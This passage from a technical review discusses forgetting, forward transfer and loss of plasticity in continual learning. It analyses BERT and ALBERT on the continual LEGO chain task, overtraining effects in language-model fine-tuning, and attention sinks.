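The area score measures how well a complete system learns new tasks, including any delay caused by its protection against forgetting. The probe tests whether the features the system kept are useful. If a system does well on the probe but badly on the area score, its designer should look for a way to protect the same features without slowing new learning as much.

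More recent results support the view that protecting old tasks need not make new ones harder to learn. In the language model experiments in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, equal replay of old tasks raised accuracy on newly learned tasks in one of the four main settings and barely changed it in the other three.

### Better features despite forgetting

A network can forget and still become a better starting point for new tasks. In *Continual Learners are Incremental Model Generalizers*, Yoon, Hwang and Cao (2023) trained image transformers on nine ImageNet tasks in sequence, each with 100 classes. After the last task, a linear probe on the first task was 6.0 percentage points less accurate than just after the first task. But when they retrained the whole network on the first task, it was 6.9 points more accurate than if they had retrained it at that earlier stage.

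The benefit extended to a tenth task that the network had never seen. After fine-tuning on that task, the network reached 64.6% accuracy if it had learned six earlier tasks and 77.8% if it had learned nine. Yoon and colleagues think that the network lost features specific to particular classes while building up general ones, such as edges and textures. They suggest that forgetting the specific features makes room for the general ones. The results don't establish this, because a network that has learned more tasks has also seen more images. They do show that the network accumulated something useful despite forgetting.

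In a related test, Yoon and colleagues froze either the two lowest or the two deepest layers after the first task. With labelled images, both versions gained less from the later tasks than a network with no frozen layers. Features learned from a single task may not be good enough to preserve so early.

These findings are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. Yoon and colleagues mainly followed the same network as it learned more tasks, whereas Chen and colleagues compared different methods on the same sequence. A network can have better features after nine tasks than after one, even if it forgets much of the first task, and its features might be better still if it forgot less.

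Yoon and colleagues' comparison of methods is inconclusive on that last point. They tested SI, which penalizes changes to important weights, and DER, which replays old examples along with the network's old predictions. On the first ImageNet task, both methods' probe scores were about one point higher than those of plain training, but their scores after full retraining were one to two points lower, and differences this small may be noise.

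A linear probe can miss much of what full retraining reveals. Yoon and colleagues found a larger discrepancy between the two in networks trained to fill in hidden parts of images without labels. On the first task, these networks had a probe accuracy of 17.5%, compared with 33.7% for networks trained on labels. After full retraining, they were slightly ahead, at 73.2% against 71.9%.

### When a network becomes worse at learning

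Past training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), a preprint that Dohare and colleagues' 2024 paper built on, showed a severe loss over thousands of tasks made from ImageNet. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same problem in DQN and Rainbow, two standard methods for learning from rewards.

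*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) lists four causes that researchers have proposed. One is that units become inactive. A ReLU, a common type of unit, computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs max(0, *z*). If *z* is negative for every training example, the output and the gradient for the unit's weights are always zero, so training on those examples can't reactivate the unit.

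Another proposed cause is that weights grow, so an update of a given size changes them proportionally less. The same update turns a weight vector of length 10 about a tenth as far as one of length 1. Features can also become redundant, which leaves the next task with fewer distinct signals to combine.

The last proposed cause is the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope changes as the weights move. In the one-weight example from the previous section, each step multiplied the distance to the solution by $1-\eta k$, where $k$ is the curvature and $\eta$ the step size. If $k$ exceeds $2/\eta$, every step overshoots by more than the last. With $\eta k=2.1$, the distance grows by 10% with each step. A network with high curvature in some directions needs small steps, which slow learning in the others.

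The causes may well act together, and none explains every case. Experiments that change the units show that inactivity matters. A CReLU unit outputs both max(0, *z*) and max(0, −*z*), so one output is active unless *z* is zero. Replacing ReLUs with CReLUs reduced the loss of plasticity in the reinforcement learning study, but the agents still couldn't reuse past experience effectively. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks keep their plasticity, which also suggests that nonlinear units are part of the problem. But linear networks can represent only linear relationships, so switching to them isn't a solution.

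Most remedies for loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new tasks, partly return the network to a fresh state. Dohare and colleagues reset units that contribute little. Other methods shrink the weights and add noise, or pull them toward their initial values. Any of these methods could also remove something learned earlier that would help with a later task.

### Longer pre-training can make fine-tuning harder

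Most of this evidence comes from small networks or from agents that learn from rewards, but in 2025 Springer and colleagues found a related problem in language models. They took versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pre-training, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pre-training. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Its overall performance fell to the level of the 1.5-trillion version. They call this catastrophic overtraining, and did not see it in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo at up to 3 trillion tokens.

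The saved versions also differed in learning rate, which falls during pre-training. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then tuned the fine-tuning learning rate for each new task. With very long pre-training, performance on the new task got worse for two of six datasets, while forgetting, measured by how well the models predicted ordinary web text, got worse for four.

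Adding random noise to the weights had a similar effect. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a standard approximation to explain why. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$, the loss on the pre-training data rises by about

$$\frac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

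where $\kappa$ is the curvature of that loss in the direction of the change. A model in a sharp valley, where curvature is high, forgets more from an update of the same size.

Springer and colleagues also analysed a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ reduces the error by $\sigma^2$. If noise of variance $\gamma^2$ later disturbs the weights, the feature also adds about $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ of error, where *d* is the width of the network. Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.1. A feature of strength 1 reduces the error by 1 and adds only 0.1. A feature of strength 0.05 reduces it by 0.0025 but adds 0.005, so learning it improves the original network but makes the disturbed one worse.

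Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the learning rate contributes to forgetting after fine-tuning, as does the number of tokens. Curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is the same stability limit as in the one-weight example. Lowering $\eta$ raises the limit and allows the model to settle in a sharper valley. In two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pre-training, estimated sharpness was flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In one of them, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

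Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The main experiments also track only *training* loss on the new task, so they can't show whether sharper models learn new tasks less well. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more prone both to learn new features and to forget old ones, which is almost the opposite of classic plasticity loss. Their explanation also doesn't rule out a separate effect of pre-training length, because all of Springer and colleagues' small models ended at a learning rate of zero.

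Studies that change the pre-training recipe provide stronger evidence. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. Before fine-tuning, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 points below the best model with a falling rate, but afterwards it was 1.1 points ahead. Their 1-billion-parameter model went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 ahead.

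Watts and colleagues reduced sharpness directly, with a method that minimizes the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. In a model with 60 million parameters, fine-tuning on code then raised the loss on web text by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 without the method, at the same performance on code. When they used the method only for a final 50 billion tokens of training on a billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on mathematics caused 31% less forgetting. The advantage remained when they compared small models with equal pre-training loss, so it didn't come merely from learning less before fine-tuning.

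*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about forward transfer, because it measures performance on the new tasks themselves. The experiments varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. In a billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual value of 0.1 gave the lowest pre-training loss of the values tested, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

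These studies show that the best model before fine-tuning is not always the best one to fine-tune, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters. They all compare one pre-trained model with another, so they don't show that pre-training is worse than starting from random weights.

### Answers, features and the ability to learn

How forgetting affects transfer depends on what the network loses. A network may lose an old answer but keep the features or procedure behind it, which need not hurt later learning. For example, ALBERT's accuracy on old vocabularies collapsed even as it learned new ones faster. One sign of this kind of loss is that the network regains its old accuracy with much less training than it would need from scratch.

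Losing a feature reduces forward transfer only if a later task could have used it. Transfer improved in Yoon and colleagues' networks even though they lost class-specific features. To test whether a loss matters, a researcher can save the network before and after the forgetting and train both copies on the later task, without protecting either from further forgetting. A drop in old-task accuracy doesn't show whether the later task needed what was lost.

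A network that has lost some of its *ability to learn* can be slow to learn even tasks unrelated to anything it has seen. Researchers can test for this by training the old network and a fresh one on an unrelated task with plenty of data. An overtrained language model might pass that test, since its main problem is that new training damages what it has already learned. Gentler fine-tuning can limit that damage, but a network with many inactive units may need some of them reset, even if that erases a few old features.

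## An experiment in which one transformer transfers well and another poorly

Continual LEGO, the chain experiment by Redman and colleagues, can help distinguish a lost answer from a lost ability. Its three tasks have the same structure and differ only in their words, so a network that learned the structure from the first task would have little left to learn on the other two. ALBERT came close to this, but BERT, trained on the same data, did not.

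### A task built from a triangle

An equilateral triangle with labelled corners fits into its own outline in six ways. It can stay as it is, turn by 120 or 240 degrees, or flip over one of three axes. Redman and colleagues call these moves "val", "rotate", "spin", "flip", "reflect" and "mirror". Any two moves in a row have the same effect as one of the six, so a table of 36 pairs covers every combination. Mathematicians call a set of moves like this a group.

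The order of the moves usually matters. "Rotate" followed by "reflect" gives "flip", while "reflect" followed by "rotate" gives "mirror". Two reflections over the same axis cancel out.

A chain starts with one of the six positions and applies one move after another. In the paper's notation, where ∘ means "followed by", the chain introduced earlier is:

a = spin, b = a∘val, c = b∘reflect, d = c∘reflect

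The triangle explains why "reflect" swaps the two values. "Spin" followed by "reflect" has the same effect as "mirror", and reflecting again undoes it.

The network receives the clauses in shuffled order, with randomly chosen letters, and has to find the values without writing out intermediate steps. The continual version adapts code from Zhang and colleagues. In their original setup, a classifier uses the network's final vector for the first letter of each clause to pick a value, and all the answers come out at once.

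### Three vocabularies, one structure

Each task in continual LEGO uses only two positions as values and two moves as instructions. One instruction keeps the value and the other swaps it:

| Task | Values | Keeps | Swaps | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spin, mirror | val | reflect | a = spin, b = a∘val, c = b∘reflect, d = c∘reflect | spin, spin, mirror, spin |
| 2 | rotate, reflect | val | mirror | a = rotate, b = a∘val, c = b∘mirror, d = c∘val | rotate, rotate, reflect, reflect |
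| 3 | val, flip | val | flip | a = val, b = a∘flip, c = b∘flip, d = c∘flip | val, flip, val, flip |

According to the appendix, each of the six words is an answer in exactly one task, so a right answer in one task is always wrong in the others. The paper's main text can also be read as making "val" a possible answer in all three tasks. The appendix's version fits the results better. If the tasks shared an answer, a network using the wrong vocabulary would still be right some of the time, and its accuracy could hardly have fallen to nearly zero, as it did.

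Each task has only one instruction that swaps, so the order of the instructions no longer matters. The value at any point depends on the starting value and on whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even.

### Training and testing

Redman and colleagues trained the full-size versions of BERT and ALBERT, each with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer, for 100 epochs on each task in turn. Each task had 60,000 training examples and 6,000 test examples. With batches of 500, each model received 12,000 weight updates per task. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

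The networks trained on the first four values of a chain and were tested on up to six. Zhang and colleagues had trained on six values and tested on twelve, but chains that long proved difficult, especially when all six positions were used.

The inputs probably contained six clauses from the start. The original code generates 10,000 training and 1,000 test examples for every clause in a chain, which for six clauses gives exactly the numbers in the continual version. If so, the networks would have seen the fifth and sixth clauses during training, but without feedback on their values. A wrong fifth value then couldn't be due to an unfamiliar input length. This design would also rule out the simplest shortcut, counting all the swaps in the input, because that would give the sixth value instead of the fourth.

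### Results on the three tasks

Both networks reached 100% accuracy on the fourth value in the first task. They differed only on the longer chains, where ALBERT did well and BERT stayed at chance.

On the second and third tasks, ALBERT learned the practised values in fewer epochs, and its accuracy on the longer chains rose quickly too. BERT took longer to level off, and one of its four seeds failed on the new vocabularies.

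That one failure in four runs is weak evidence by itself, since it is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 80%, and ALBERT's four successes are compatible with a rate of up to 60%. The difference on longer chains is much better established, because Zhang and colleagues had already found it in every run of the single-task version. The learning-rate schedule may have slowed learning on the later tasks, but it was the same for both networks, so it can't explain the difference between them unless BERT is more sensitive to it.

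### Changing the number of layers and heads

Redman and colleagues then varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer, again with four seeds for each combination. They measured forward transfer from the first task to the second, how well the network retained the first task, and accuracy on the fourth and fifth values at the end of the third task.

| | BERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
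| Fourth value | Two layers can be enough, given sufficient heads; 12 layers sometimes do worse | Perfect with at least four layers |
| Fifth value | Generally poor | Nearly perfect with at least six layers |
| Forward transfer | Present in some networks, with no clear relation to size | Largely present with at least four layers |
| Retention of the first task | None | Almost none |

The fourth value is three links away from the first, so a two-layer BERT can't be resolving one link per layer and must be handling several at once. ALBERT needs four layers to get the fourth value right and six to get the fifth, which looks more like a step-by-step procedure, but the match isn't exact. With chains of twelve, Zhang and colleagues found that the minimum depth seemed to grow more slowly than the length of the chain.

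The sweep makes the comparison more convincing, because ALBERT's advantage doesn't depend on one lucky choice of size. Some BERT networks did transfer, so BERT's transfer is better described as unreliable than absent. The typical speedup for either network is hard to estimate because the paper shows the ratios as colours on a logarithmic scale.

The retention score has a flaw in its printed formula. According to the description, it compares accuracy on the first task before and after training on the second:

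$$\frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{\text{after}+\text{before}}$$

This is 0 if nothing changes and −1 if accuracy falls to zero. The printed version takes the "before" value from the first ten epochs of the first task, when the network had barely begun to learn it. It also divides the result by ten, so the score can't go below −0.1. The accuracy curves, which don't depend on the formula, show the same collapse.

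### Why zero is a strange score

When the full-size networks moved to a new vocabulary, their accuracy on the previous ones fell to nearly 0%, which Redman and colleagues describe as complete catastrophic forgetting. This is lower than guessing would produce. A network that had forgotten the first task would score 50% by guessing between that task's two values, and about 17% by guessing among all six words. A score near zero means that the network almost never gives the old answers.

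One would expect training on the second task to produce this result. "Spin" and "mirror" are never right in that task, so training lowers their scores. Suppose that on some old chain the network gives "spin", the right answer, a score of 6, "mirror" a score of 1, and "rotate" and "reflect" a score of −2 each. If training lowers the scores of both old words by 5 and raises those of both new words by 5, the scores become 1, −4, 3 and 3. The network is now always wrong on this chain, but it still ranks "spin" above "mirror" by the same margin.

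ALBERT may therefore have kept its procedure for following a chain and lost only the connection to the old words. The paper doesn't test this, but ALBERT's faster learning of each new vocabulary supports it, because something from the earlier tasks must have survived to cause the speedup. The zero isn't evidence either way, since it would be the same whether the network still followed old chains correctly or produced new words at random.

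Other experiments show that a model can retain knowledge even when it fails to answer questions about it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a language model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 updates. To check whether the facts were gone, they retrained the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to 96%, even when they began the retraining after the model had finished training on the new people. The retraining didn't include the test questions, so the model must still have had most of the facts.

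In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to continual LEGO, because the new answers came from a separate part of the vocabulary. They trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, with the answers for each group drawn from a different set of words, then on new people with answers drawn only from the second set. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that group, and later declined slowly. When the new answers came from both sets, there was only a slow, steady decline.

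A simplified model explains the collapse. If $h_a$ is the internal vector for an old fact, training on new facts initially moves it at the rate

$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the questions have in common and $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient of the new facts. Neither quantity depends on which old fact it is, so all the old vectors shift together. The shift favours the new answers but leaves the differences between old facts mostly intact. In the transformer, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the answer scores, and the collapse disappeared.

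The same subtraction would be easy to try on ALBERT. An even simpler test is to give it old chains and compare only its scores for "spin" and "mirror". Accuracy near 100% would show that the network had retained the old task. Accuracy near 50% would be harder to interpret. Because "reflect" has changed from an instruction to a value, the network might still be able to follow chains but misread the old instructions.

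A relearning test would avoid that problem, but the version used by Zheng and colleagues needs a change. Their facts about one person don't reveal facts about another, whereas every chain in a task here follows the same rule, so any network would relearn the old task with enough retraining. The test should therefore measure speed, comparing how quickly ALBERT relearns an old vocabulary with how quickly it learns a fourth one it has never seen. A comparison with training from scratch wouldn't be enough, because ALBERT learns any new vocabulary of this kind quickly. If it relearned "spin" and "mirror" faster than the fourth vocabulary, it would have kept something specific to the old words. If the two took equally long, only the general procedure would have helped.

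### Replaying 1% of the old data

Redman and colleagues trained small versions of both networks, with six layers and one head per layer, on new data randomly mixed with 1% of the old training data, or 600 examples per task. This almost completely prevented forgetting without reducing forward transfer or accuracy on longer chains.

The BERT result is less informative than it seems, because the forgetting curves show accuracy on the fifth value, where BERT networks generally did little better than chance even on the current task. When their accuracy rises from 0% back to its earlier level, they may therefore be doing little more than guessing between the right two words again.

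Such a small amount of replay usually isn't enough. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) measured forgetting in image classifiers in two ways, as the drop in the network's own accuracy and as the drop in the accuracy of a linear probe on its features. A small store of old images was enough to protect the features, but preserving the network's own accuracy usually took a much larger one. The gap between the two measures closed only when nearly all the old data was available. Many different boundaries between two classes can fit a handful of stored images, but most of them fail on other images.

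Continual LEGO leaves much less room for error. With two starting values and five choices between two instructions, there are only 64 six-clause chains, ignoring letters and clause order. A store of 600 examples would contain each chain about nine times. If the transformer has retained the procedure, the stored examples only need to preserve the link between the old words and that procedure. The success of 1% replay fits this explanation, but it may also reflect how simple the tasks are.

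### Combining what the tasks taught

A network can handle each of three tasks separately and still fail when a problem mixes them. To test this, Redman and colleagues made a new set of tasks that all shared one value. Suppose the values are "val" and "flip" in one task, "val" and "reflect" in another, and "val" and "mirror" in the last. A mixed chain could then go from "val" to "flip", back to "val" and on to "mirror". Each step occurs in one of the tasks, but no task contains the whole chain.

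The small networks learned the tasks one after another and then faced the "full" task, which includes mixed chains. ALBERT's accuracy on the fifth value depended strongly on its training:

| Training | ALBERT's accuracy on the fifth value |
|---|---|
| Separate tasks, no replay | about 35% |
| Separate tasks with replay | nearly 60% |
| Full task | 85% |

Redman and colleagues describe 35% as a little better than chance. If the three tasks share a single value, the full task has four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%. Part of the low score is probably ordinary forgetting, since a network that has just finished the third task will tend to answer in that task's words. Replay should remove most of this forgetting, so the remaining gap of about 25 points to a network trained on the full task is a better measure of how hard it was for ALBERT to combine the tasks. Measured from 25%,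 replay took ALBERT a little more than halfway to that network's score.

This result shows that ALBERT's procedure is not fully general. A network that had learned each step separately and could apply it anywhere would solve any mixed chain of familiar steps. ALBERT apparently learned something narrower, perhaps a way of following chains that works only when all the instructions come from the same task.

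However, the test reports only the fifth and sixth values, which no network was trained to produce in any condition. A wrong answer could therefore come from the mixing or from the extra length, and even the network trained on the full task got 15% of the fifth values wrong. Accuracy on the fourth value would have isolated the effect of mixing. The problem is worse for BERT, which had a similar pattern of results but did poorly on longer chains anyway.

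In a final variation, the tasks grew step by step. After the first task, the networks trained on chains that combined old and new material, and the last stage was the full task. Compared with training on the full task from the beginning, ALBERT did about as well this way, and BERT did worse.

ALBERT's recovery is not very surprising, because its last training stage was the tested task. BERT had the same last stage, but its earlier training seems to have left it worse off than starting directly on the full task, which would be negative forward transfer. Redman and colleagues think a shortcut from the first stage had become entrenched. But they don't state how long the full-task networks trained. If those networks trained on the full task for 300 epochs and the step-by-step networks for only 100, the shorter training could account for some of BERT's deficit.

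Redman and colleagues treat the step-by-step training as an upper bound on what generative replay could achieve. In generative replay, a model produces imitations of old examples, so real ones don't have to be stored. This can prevent forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 2 million parameters on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1000. Without replay, the model completely lost each earlier skill. When it also trained on its own generated examples of the old tasks, it no longer forgot them.

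But those examples imitated each old task separately, which is what ordinary replay did in continual LEGO. To produce stitched-together chains, a generator would have to invent combinations that never occurred in training and label them correctly, and a network that could do that would already have solved most of the problem.

### How far the results reach

Each of the three original tasks is a renaming of the others, whereas real tasks usually share only part of their structure. ALBERT's success shows that a transformer can reuse a procedure when little besides the words has changed. The experiment doesn't show how quickly the benefit would fade if the rules changed as well, for example if the second task had three values that follow each other in a cycle. Redman and colleagues suggest building further tasks from larger groups, which could test this.

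Limiting each task to two values also removes much of the triangle's difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues used all six positions, networks trained from random weights had trouble fitting even the training examples. No network they tested performed clearly above chance more than one value beyond the length it was trained on.

The longer chains had only two more links than the training chains. In the original task, an ALBERT trained on six values was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth but only partly successful on the ninth. A test that stops two links past the training length can't detect a drop like that, so it doesn't show that ALBERT could follow a chain of any length.

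The networks are also small and of an older kind, and they give all their answers in a single pass. Most current language models write one token at a time. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) adapts the LEGO task to such models by listing the instructions first and then having the model write out the values one by one. The model can use the value it has just written to find the next, using the same weights each time. It therefore repeats a single procedure even if its layers don't share weights, so a contrast like the one between BERT and ALBERT might be much smaller.

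Even for BERT, the findings apply only to networks that start from random weights. Zhang and colleagues found that a BERT already trained on ordinary text learned the original task in far fewer epochs and did much better on longer chains. No continual LEGO experiment has tested whether such a BERT would also transfer more reliably from one vocabulary to the next.

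## What the attention patterns in that experiment show

Much of pre-trained BERT's advantage on the chain task probably comes from its attention heads. Zhang and colleagues found heads with both of the patterns described earlier, association (between occurrences of the same letter) and manipulation (within a clause), in a BERT trained on ordinary text but not on any chains.

Pre-trained BERT did just as well when Zhang and colleagues replaced symbols such as "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens, which suggests that its success didn't depend on having already learned what those symbols mean. This result doesn't prove that the heads were responsible, because pre-training changes every other part of the network too.

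### Building the patterns into an untrained network

To test the heads separately, Zhang and colleagues used a procedure they call mimicking. In each layer of a BERT with random weights, they picked two heads at random and trained one to produce an ideal manipulation pattern and the other an ideal association pattern. The inputs at this stage were random strings of tokens, so they contained no language or chains. They then trained the network on the chain task.

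The manipulation target is local. Each token gives weights of .1, .2, .4, .2 and .1 to five adjacent positions, with itself in the middle. The association target gives equal weight to every other occurrence of the same token and none to the token itself, so the second *a* in "a = 1; b = −a" should attend only to the first. The network learns both by minimizing

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\text{KL}\bigl(m^{(l)}_t\,\|\,\tilde M_t\bigr)+\text{KL}\bigl(a^{(l)}_t\,\|\,\tilde A_t\bigr)\Bigr)\right]$$

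where $m^{(l)}_t$ and $a^{(l)}_t$ are the attention weights of token *t* in the two chosen heads of layer *l*, $\tilde M_t$ and $\tilde A_t$ are the targets, and *T* is the length of the input. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of weights differ and is 0 when they are identical.

The mimicking network did much better on longer chains than a BERT trained from random weights, and recovered much of the benefit of pre-training. On the harder version with all six positions of the triangle, it matched and even outperformed pre-trained BERT.

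Mimicking the attention pattern first and then measuring performance shows that a network can get much of the benefit of pre-training without any knowledge of language. A picture of attention in a network that performs well is weaker evidence, because pre-training might have caused the pattern and the performance independently.

The experiment doesn't show that pre-trained BERT relies on its own association and manipulation heads. The loss can also change any weight that affects attention, including the token vectors and the feed-forward networks of lower layers, so some of the benefit may come from outside the chosen heads. A stricter control would train the heads toward patterns that are useless for the task, such as attending to random positions.

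Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, ran a similar test on a much larger scale. They began with a transformer pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of images. A new network with random weights then learned to classify images from ImageNet, using the old network's attention patterns but learning everything else itself:

| What the new network received | Accuracy |
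|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.0% |
| Attention patterns, copied for every image | 85.1% |
| Attention patterns, as a training target | 85.7% |
| All the pre-trained weights | 85.7% |

Transferring the attention patterns alone helped as much as transferring all the weights. But Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the test with 11 families of pre-trained networks, and four of them made the new network worse than training from scratch, by up to 5.1 percentage points. The new network had a standard design that lacked some components of the pre-trained ones. Adding those components, with random weights, made the transfer succeed in all four cases, although they didn't help a network trained from scratch. Attention patterns may therefore be useful only in the architecture in which they developed.

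A researcher could apply the same method to continual LEGO by training ALBERT on the first vocabulary, then giving its attention patterns to a fresh ALBERT before it learns the second. If the fresh network learned the second vocabulary as quickly as the original did, the patterns alone could account for the forward transfer.

### Reading the values layer by layer

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of a loop in ALBERT. They used a linear probe on each layer of a trained network to predict a variable's value from its vector. If the network resolves one link per layer, the probes should predict the first few values in early layers and each later value a fixed number of layers after the one before it.

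ALBERT came closer to following a straight line than BERT, though neither network followed one perfectly. Consistent with this, ALBERT got the next value right as soon as it had learned the values it was trained on, whereas BERT's accuracy on that value rose slowly and stayed low.

A probe can detect a value that the network never uses, so the researchers also tried to encourage a loop directly. If each pass through the shared layer resolves one more link, passes after the last link should not change the answers. They trained ALBERT with between 6 and 12 passes, chosen at random for each batch, and tested it with 12. It did better on longer chains than an ALBERT that always used 12 passes. This suggests that a loop-like procedure helps, but it doesn't show that ordinary ALBERT uses one.

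Another of their results is evidence against a simple loop in which each layer resolves only one link. Networks with 12 layers generalized better when the training chains were longer, even when the full chain had 20 variables and training covered the first 14. A simple loop couldn't reach the end of such a chain in 12 layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer training chains may have led the networks to a more compact method.

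### ALBERT and the preceding clause

The full-size networks have too many attention patterns to study individually, so Redman and colleagues examined the small versions, which have only six, one per layer. They averaged the patterns over four training runs and 50 inputs.

In ALBERT, the tokens of each clause attended mainly to the preceding clause, most clearly in the later layers. This pattern became stronger after training on the second vocabulary. BERT attended less to the preceding clause, and this attention decreased in its later layers.

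A network that follows the chain has to get information from the preceding clause, which defines the variable it needs, and combine that information with the instruction in the current clause. One head can do both because each token has its own attention weights. For example, in "c = b∘reflect", the token *c* could first attend to *b* and "reflect". Its vector would then contain the letter to search for, so in the next layer *c* could attend directly to the clause that defines *b*.

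With this scheme, the first layer would collect the contents of each clause and each later layer would resolve one link. The fourth value would need four layers, as it did in ALBERT, and the fifth would need five. ALBERT needed six for the fifth, but Redman and colleagues mention only layer counts of 2, 4, 6 and 12, so they may not have tried five. The scheme would also explain why attention to the preceding clause was stronger in later layers, but other procedures could fit these results.

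### BERT and a single token

In the example that Redman and colleagues show, every token in BERT attended to the same token in the first clause from the fifth layer onward. On average, too, attention in BERT's later layers concentrated on the first clause, while attention in ALBERT's did not. The concentration was slightly weaker after the second vocabulary.

Redman and colleagues interpret ALBERT's attention pattern as a sign of a general, loop-like solution and BERT's as a sign of a shortcut. They argue that a loop would produce attention to the preceding clause, which ALBERT shows on both vocabularies. ALBERT also generalizes to longer chains and transfers well, while BERT lacks the pattern and does worse at both. They suggest that these differences in computation could explain the differences in performance, but acknowledge that causal evidence for the loop is still missing.

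The persistence of the patterns is weak support for this explanation, because BERT's pattern also persisted and BERT transferred less reliably. Any other difference between the two architectures could also be responsible. Comparing BERT networks with each other would be more informative. Some of them did show forward transfer, and if attention patterns explain transfer, those networks should attend more to the preceding clause or less to the single token than the rest.

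Redman and colleagues also measured how much the attention patterns changed. They gave a network chains from the first vocabulary before and after it trained on the second, turned each attention pattern into a list of numbers, and calculated the cosine between the two lists. The patterns stayed more similar when training included a replay buffer with 10% of the old data. This suggests that replay helps preserve the network's attention patterns as well as its answers.

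A high cosine doesn't necessarily mean that the network has kept its procedure. Suppose every token gives .8 of its attention to one fixed token and .2 to the token it actually needs. If training moves that .2 to a completely different token, the cosine is still

$$\frac{.8^2}{.8^2+.2^2}\approx .94$$

The cosine can also understate how similar two attention patterns are. If each token moved all its attention from one token of the preceding clause to another, the cosine would be 0 even though the network still attended only to that clause.

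### Which clause is the first

The clauses in these experiments were shuffled, so "first" and "preceding" can refer to either the order of the text or the order of the chain. Redman and colleagues don't specify which. In the input "c = b∘reflect; a = spin; b = a∘val", the clause for *c* comes first in the text, but the chain starts at *a*.

For ALBERT, only chain order would support the idea of a loop. When six clauses are shuffled at random, the clause that a variable depends on comes immediately before it in the text only one time in six. Attention to the preceding clause in the text would therefore usually go to the wrong clause, which is hard to reconcile with ALBERT's high accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also used chain order in their own attention pictures.

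Another possibility is that the analysis used unshuffled inputs. Text order and chain order would then match, so a head that always attended to the previous clause would appear to follow the chain. Testing on shuffled inputs would rule this out.

The interpretation of the BERT result depends on whether "first clause" means the first in the chain or the first in the text. The first clause in the chain contains the starting value, which every answer depends on. If all tokens attend to that clause, BERT may be combining the starting value with a count of swaps from earlier layers. The first clause in the text contains the starting value only one time in six, and there is no obvious reason for every token to attend to it.

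The simplest test is to shuffle the same chain in several ways and record which token receives the attention. If that token is always the starting value, wherever it appears, BERT is probably using that value. If the token is always in the same position, it is more likely to be an attention sink.

### Attention with nowhere to go

An attention sink is a token that receives a great deal of attention but contributes little information. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, that both conditions are essential, so a token that receives a lot of attention because it is useful is not a sink.

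Attention sinks form because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing, even when no other token is relevant. An association head has this problem with any letter that occurs only once, such as the last variable in a chain. It can then attend to a token with a value vector close to zero. A pattern with .95 of the attention on such a token may look striking, but the head passes on very little.

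Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require this behaviour. In the paper's task, a network has to output the average of the tokens so far when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. To produce the average, the head needs value vectors that preserve the tokens' contents, so any attention to those tokens at other positions would leak their contents into the output. A one-layer softmax network that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore give nearly all its attention at every non-trigger position to the contentless marker at the start of the input. A network whose attention weights don't have to sum to 1 can solve the task without a sink.

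Trained language models have similar heads, which can be inactive on some inputs and important on others. Ran-Milo describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but attends to the first token on encyclopedia text.

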